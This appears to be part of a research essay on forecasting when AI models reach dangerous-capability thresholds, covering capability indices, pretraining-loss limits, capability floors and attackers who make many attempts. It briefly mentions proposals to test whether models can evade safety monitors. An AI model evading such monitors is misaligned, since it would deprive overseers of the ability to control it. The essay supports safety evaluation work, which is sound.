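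## What each answer implies for forecasting dangerous capabilities

Safeguards take time to build and test, so developers need to know roughly when a model will cross a danger threshold, as well as whether the latest one already has. Forecasters usually extend the trend of a capability index to estimate when it will reach the level at which they expect the dangerous ability to appear. The likely error in that estimate depends on how closely the ability follows the index.

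### From an index to a date

Suppose scores on a test of the dangerous ability have a straight-line relation to the index:

ability = a + L × index + residual

Here a is a constant, and L is how much ability a model gains with each index point. If the index is now at I and grows by g points a year, it will be at I + g × t after t years. The ability therefore reaches a threshold T when

t = (T − a − L × I − residual) ÷ (L × g)

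If the forecaster knows everything on the right except the residual, then

spread of the crossing date = standard deviation of the residual ÷ (L × g)

If residuals follow a bell curve, the date has about a two-thirds chance of falling within one spread of the forecast. The table shows two invented cases in which the index grows by 15.5 points a year, close to the pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in 2024 and 2025.

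| Case | L | Standard deviation of the residual | Spread of the date | Correlation with the index | Head start of the first of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability follows the index closely | 1 | 5 | 4 months | 0.95 | 6 months |
| Ability follows the index loosely | 0.5 | 15 | 23 months | 0.45 | 3 years |

The correlations depend on an assumed standard deviation of 15 for the models' index scores. With the same standard deviation, a correlation between 0.67 and 0.8 gives a spread of 9 to 13 months. AGC-Bench's creativity scores have about that correlation with a general index.

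The last column matters because danger begins with the first model to cross the threshold, which is likely to have an unusually large residual. If ten developers' models have the same index score and independent residuals, the largest residual will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. A forecast for the typical model is then six months too late in the close case and three years too late in the loose case. Models trained in similar ways probably have similar residuals, which would shrink the first model's lead over the typical one.

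The formula also treats the growth rate as known. At 15.5 points a year, the index would take two years to rise by 31 points, but only one year if that rate doubled. For distant thresholds, an error in the growth rate can easily change the forecast more than the residual does.

### How past forecasts have done

The index is good at predicting at least one ordinary ability that it leaves out. METR's *time horizon* measures how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a line relating the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for a graduate-level science benchmark and a median of 62% across 18 individual benchmarks. However, this is a fairly easy test, because most of METR's tasks and most of the index's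 benchmarks have answers that a program can check.

Forecasts of dates have been less successful. Ho and colleagues calculated that a trend line extended from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just after that date. They chose the date to be as unfavorable as possible, but their own later forecast also looks too low. In late 2025 they expected the best score to keep rising by about 13 points a year on the published scale (0.55 of their units). Gemini 3 Pro then held the record at 154, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so the forecast implied about 167 a year later, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. The 7-point gap equals about half a year of progress at the forecast rate, though some of it could come from Epoch AI's regular recalculation of all the scores.

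Capability growth seems to have sped up at least twice. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The second speed-up, at Anthropic, is less certain. METR estimated it at 1.9-fold since October 2025 on the company's own version of the index (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Straight-line forecasts have been too low in both periods, so forecasters should allow more room for dangerous capabilities to arrive early than late.

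Such a change is hard to detect quickly. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a statistical test usually detected a doubling of growth within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where growth had not changed.

These forecasts cover general scores and task length, not novelty. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check answers, but is harder to apply where success is less clearly defined. An index built mostly from checkable benchmarks could therefore keep rising while judgment improves more slowly. For dangerous abilities that require judgment, L would then be smaller than the record on ordinary tasks suggests.

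### Does an index point mean anything?

A more basic objection is that no scale of AI capability has meaningful units. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree represents the same change in temperature. On the index, the distances between models depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. If a benchmark's slope is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would give different distances.

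People also design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models. The essay suggests that this could explain why both the index and METR's time horizon appeared to accelerate in 2024. If so, the two measures aren't independent evidence of an acceleration.

Epoch AI accepts that a score on its index means nothing by itself. It says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. For example, when the index was launched, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

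The forecasting formula gives the same date whatever units the scores use. If Epoch AI doubled every score, for example, g would double and L would halve. But rescaling that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can change the date. Suppose models' time horizons in three successive years are one, two and four hours. A forecaster who expects the doubling to continue predicts a horizon of 16 hours in two more years. One who extends the latest increase of two hours a year predicts that reaching 16 hours will take six years. They disagree because the first extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while the second extends one on a scale of hours.

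After one year, though, the two forecasts are much closer, at eight hours and six hours, so the objection is strongest against long-range forecasts. The objection also leaves the models' ranking mostly unchanged, as the essay grants, so developers can safely use rules that depend only on ranking. For example, they could run the full set of danger tests on any model that scores above the best model tested so far.

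### If creativity is inseparable from capability

If novel ideas come with general capability, residuals are small and developers can use the index alone to decide when to apply safeguards. They would measure it after post-training, expect an error of a few months, and set the threshold at a fixed score somewhat below the estimated danger level.

A margin of two standard deviations would catch about 98% of models before they became dangerous. That margin is 10 index points, or about eight months of growth, in the close case above, and 60 points in the loose case. If the danger level were 174, developers with the 60-point margin would have to apply safeguards from 114, roughly the score of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. A single trigger is practical only if the ability follows the index closely.

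The rule also depends on choosing the right index, which OpenAI and Anthropic debated in late 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

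In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
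|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but differ by 22 index points, which is 17 months of growth at 15.5 points a year. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates its minimum capability, but ruling out danger requires knowing the maximum. A limit on loss alone might also encourage developers to pretrain smaller models and rely more on post-training, which could be less safe.

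Loss has not followed a steadier trend than the index either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted measuring loss on a small amount of text.

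Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Similarly, a forecaster can predict any index perfectly and still be wrong about a dangerous ability, because the values of a and L come from weaker models that don't yet have that ability.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability index taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to check the results on models the public can't use. Even if creativity were inseparable from capability, the evasion tests and the research estimate would still be useful, because a capability index covers neither evasion nor how a company uses its models.

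### If capability is necessary but not sufficient

General capability might be necessary but not sufficient for dangerous novelty, as Guilford believed intelligence was for divergent thinking. A low score on a general capability index would then rule out the danger, but a high score would not show that a model was dangerous. A forecast based on the index would give the earliest date the ability could appear, though it might appear years later or never.

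Developers would need to find the floor, the score below which no model has the ability. This requires testing many weaker models. If one in ten models below a proposed floor had the ability, there would still be a 4% chance that 30 of them, chosen at random, all lacked it, so 30 failures can't rule out a rate of nearly 10%. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 models, and more in practice, because many models share designs and training text and so aren't independent cases.

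Developers could do light checks on models below the floor. For models above it, they would keep safeguards in place until direct tests gave good reason to relax them. The expected error is too much caution. If only one in five models above the floor had the ability, four in five would carry safeguards they didn't need, and some legitimate researchers would lose access to useful help. That may be acceptable for biological weapons, where a missed danger could kill many people, but it is harder to justify for milder harms.

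A floor found with general models may not hold for specialized ones. A model trained mainly on protein data, for example, could score poorly on an index that tests mathematics, programming and general knowledge, yet be very capable in biology. Developers would need to exclude such models from the rule or find a separate floor for them.

### If the two separate in both directions

If creativity and general capability are separable, a low general capability score offers little reassurance about dangerous capabilities. AlphaGo and Cicero, for example, are narrow or small systems with strong strategic ability. In the formula, separability means a small L and a large residual. With an L of 0.1 and a residual of 15, the forecast date has a spread of nearly ten years, which makes the forecast almost useless.

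A partial remedy is a multi-dimensional index, which gives each model several scores, such as one for abstract reasoning, one for scientific knowledge and one for long computer tasks. The prediction becomes

ability = a + L₁ × index₁ + L₂ × index₂ + residual

In the loose case, a second score that explained half of the residual variance would reduce the residual standard deviation from 15 to 10.6 and the spread from 23 months to 16. The forecaster would also have to predict how the second score will grow, which would add back some error.

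There is some evidence that better-designed dimensions improve predictions. Kearns built a statistical model in which a language model's size affects several separate capabilities, which in turn produce test scores with some error. The statistical model removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitting data more accurately than an earlier method that condenses a language model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them in place of its size. But the data came from a public leaderboard of language models, and success there doesn't show that the approach can predict dangerous abilities.

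Estimating several dimensions also takes more data than estimating one. Most models have scores on only a few of the available tests, so quite different sets of dimensions can fit those scores about equally well. No dimension can represent creativity unless the index includes creativity tests. Adding AGC-Bench's tasks would be a start, though tests of stories and metaphors may do little to predict whether a model can devise new weapons or new attacks on software.

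If creativity is separable in both directions, developers have to test for novelty directly. One approach is a threat simulation, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes as acting out large parts of a threat from beginning to end. Like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices, a simulation measures practical help well, but it tests known methods unless the organizers include a problem with no published solution.

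Unsolved problems are a more direct test of novelty. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that safety policies partly rely on tests to show that a model's risk is below some level, and that suitable benchmarks are running out. It suggests using unsolved problems, such as FrontierMath's open problems. The most informative would be harmless problems from the same field as the threat, such as an open question about viruses that infect only bacteria. Success would be strong evidence that a model has the ability, but failure would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the problem might be too hard.

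The safeguard rule would require testing every model that a developer has trained or equipped for a dangerous field, whatever its size or index score. An exemption based on training compute would be especially unreliable. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. Testing every relevant model is expensive, and the rule's error depends on how often the tests miss the ability, which nobody has measured for novel weapons.

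### When one success is enough

Benchmarks usually report average success, but an attacker may need only one success in many tries. Under the index's S-shaped curve, a model with a low chance p of success per try satisfies p ≈ exp(α × (C − D)), where C is its capability, D is the task's difficulty and α is the slope. With k tries, success becomes more likely than not at around p = 1/k. The model reaches that point earlier than it reaches a 50% chance on a single try, by about

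head start = ln(k) ÷ (α × yearly growth in C)

With a slope of 3 and growth of 0.55 units a year, models become dangerous about four years sooner if they get 1,000 tries. A model that fails 99.9% of the time in testing would already be dangerous to release.

The exact figure is doubtful because it depends on the extreme end of the curve, where other curves would give different answers, and because it assumes that attempts are independent and that a benchmark score can stand for the chance of success on one task. But the direction of the effect is clear. The effect should be largest for software attacks, where each attempt takes little effort and the attacker sees at once whether it worked. It should be much smaller for biological weapons, where each attempt takes time, materials and skill, and a failed one may attract attention.

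Developers should therefore set the threshold by the number of tries an attacker could make, and report the chance of at least one success as well as the average. They can also reduce the number of tries by limiting how often each account can send suspicious requests. Under the same assumptions, cutting the number of tries from 1,000 to 10 would delay the danger by nearly three years. Attackers can get around these limits by opening more accounts, and the limits don't work at all for models that people run on their own computers.

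### Abilities that the tests missed

A new prompt, tool or stage of training can raise a model's dangerous ability after a developer has tested it. In the formula, this raises *a* without changing the index, and it brings the date forward by the rise divided by *L* × *g*. The same rise therefore saves more time when the ability depends less on general capability. A gain of 10 points shortens the wait by about eight months in the close case and 15 months in the loose one.

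Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena from its release date, then uses that rating to predict scores on three benchmarks for software engineering, hacking and AI research. It makes two forecasts for each benchmark, one for models with little optimization of prompts and tools and one for models with a lot. The second forecast is the better guide for safety because attackers will use whatever prompts and tools work best.

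Even that forecast can include only the techniques people know about. A forecast of ARC-AGI-3 scores made before Zeng and colleagues devised their procedure would have missed the large gain it brought. Developers should add a margin to their forecasts at least as large as the gains that new techniques have produced on similar tests, and repeat the danger tests when a better technique appears. If a retest reveals a danger, a company can still add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to copies people have already downloaded, so open-weight models need a larger margin from the start.
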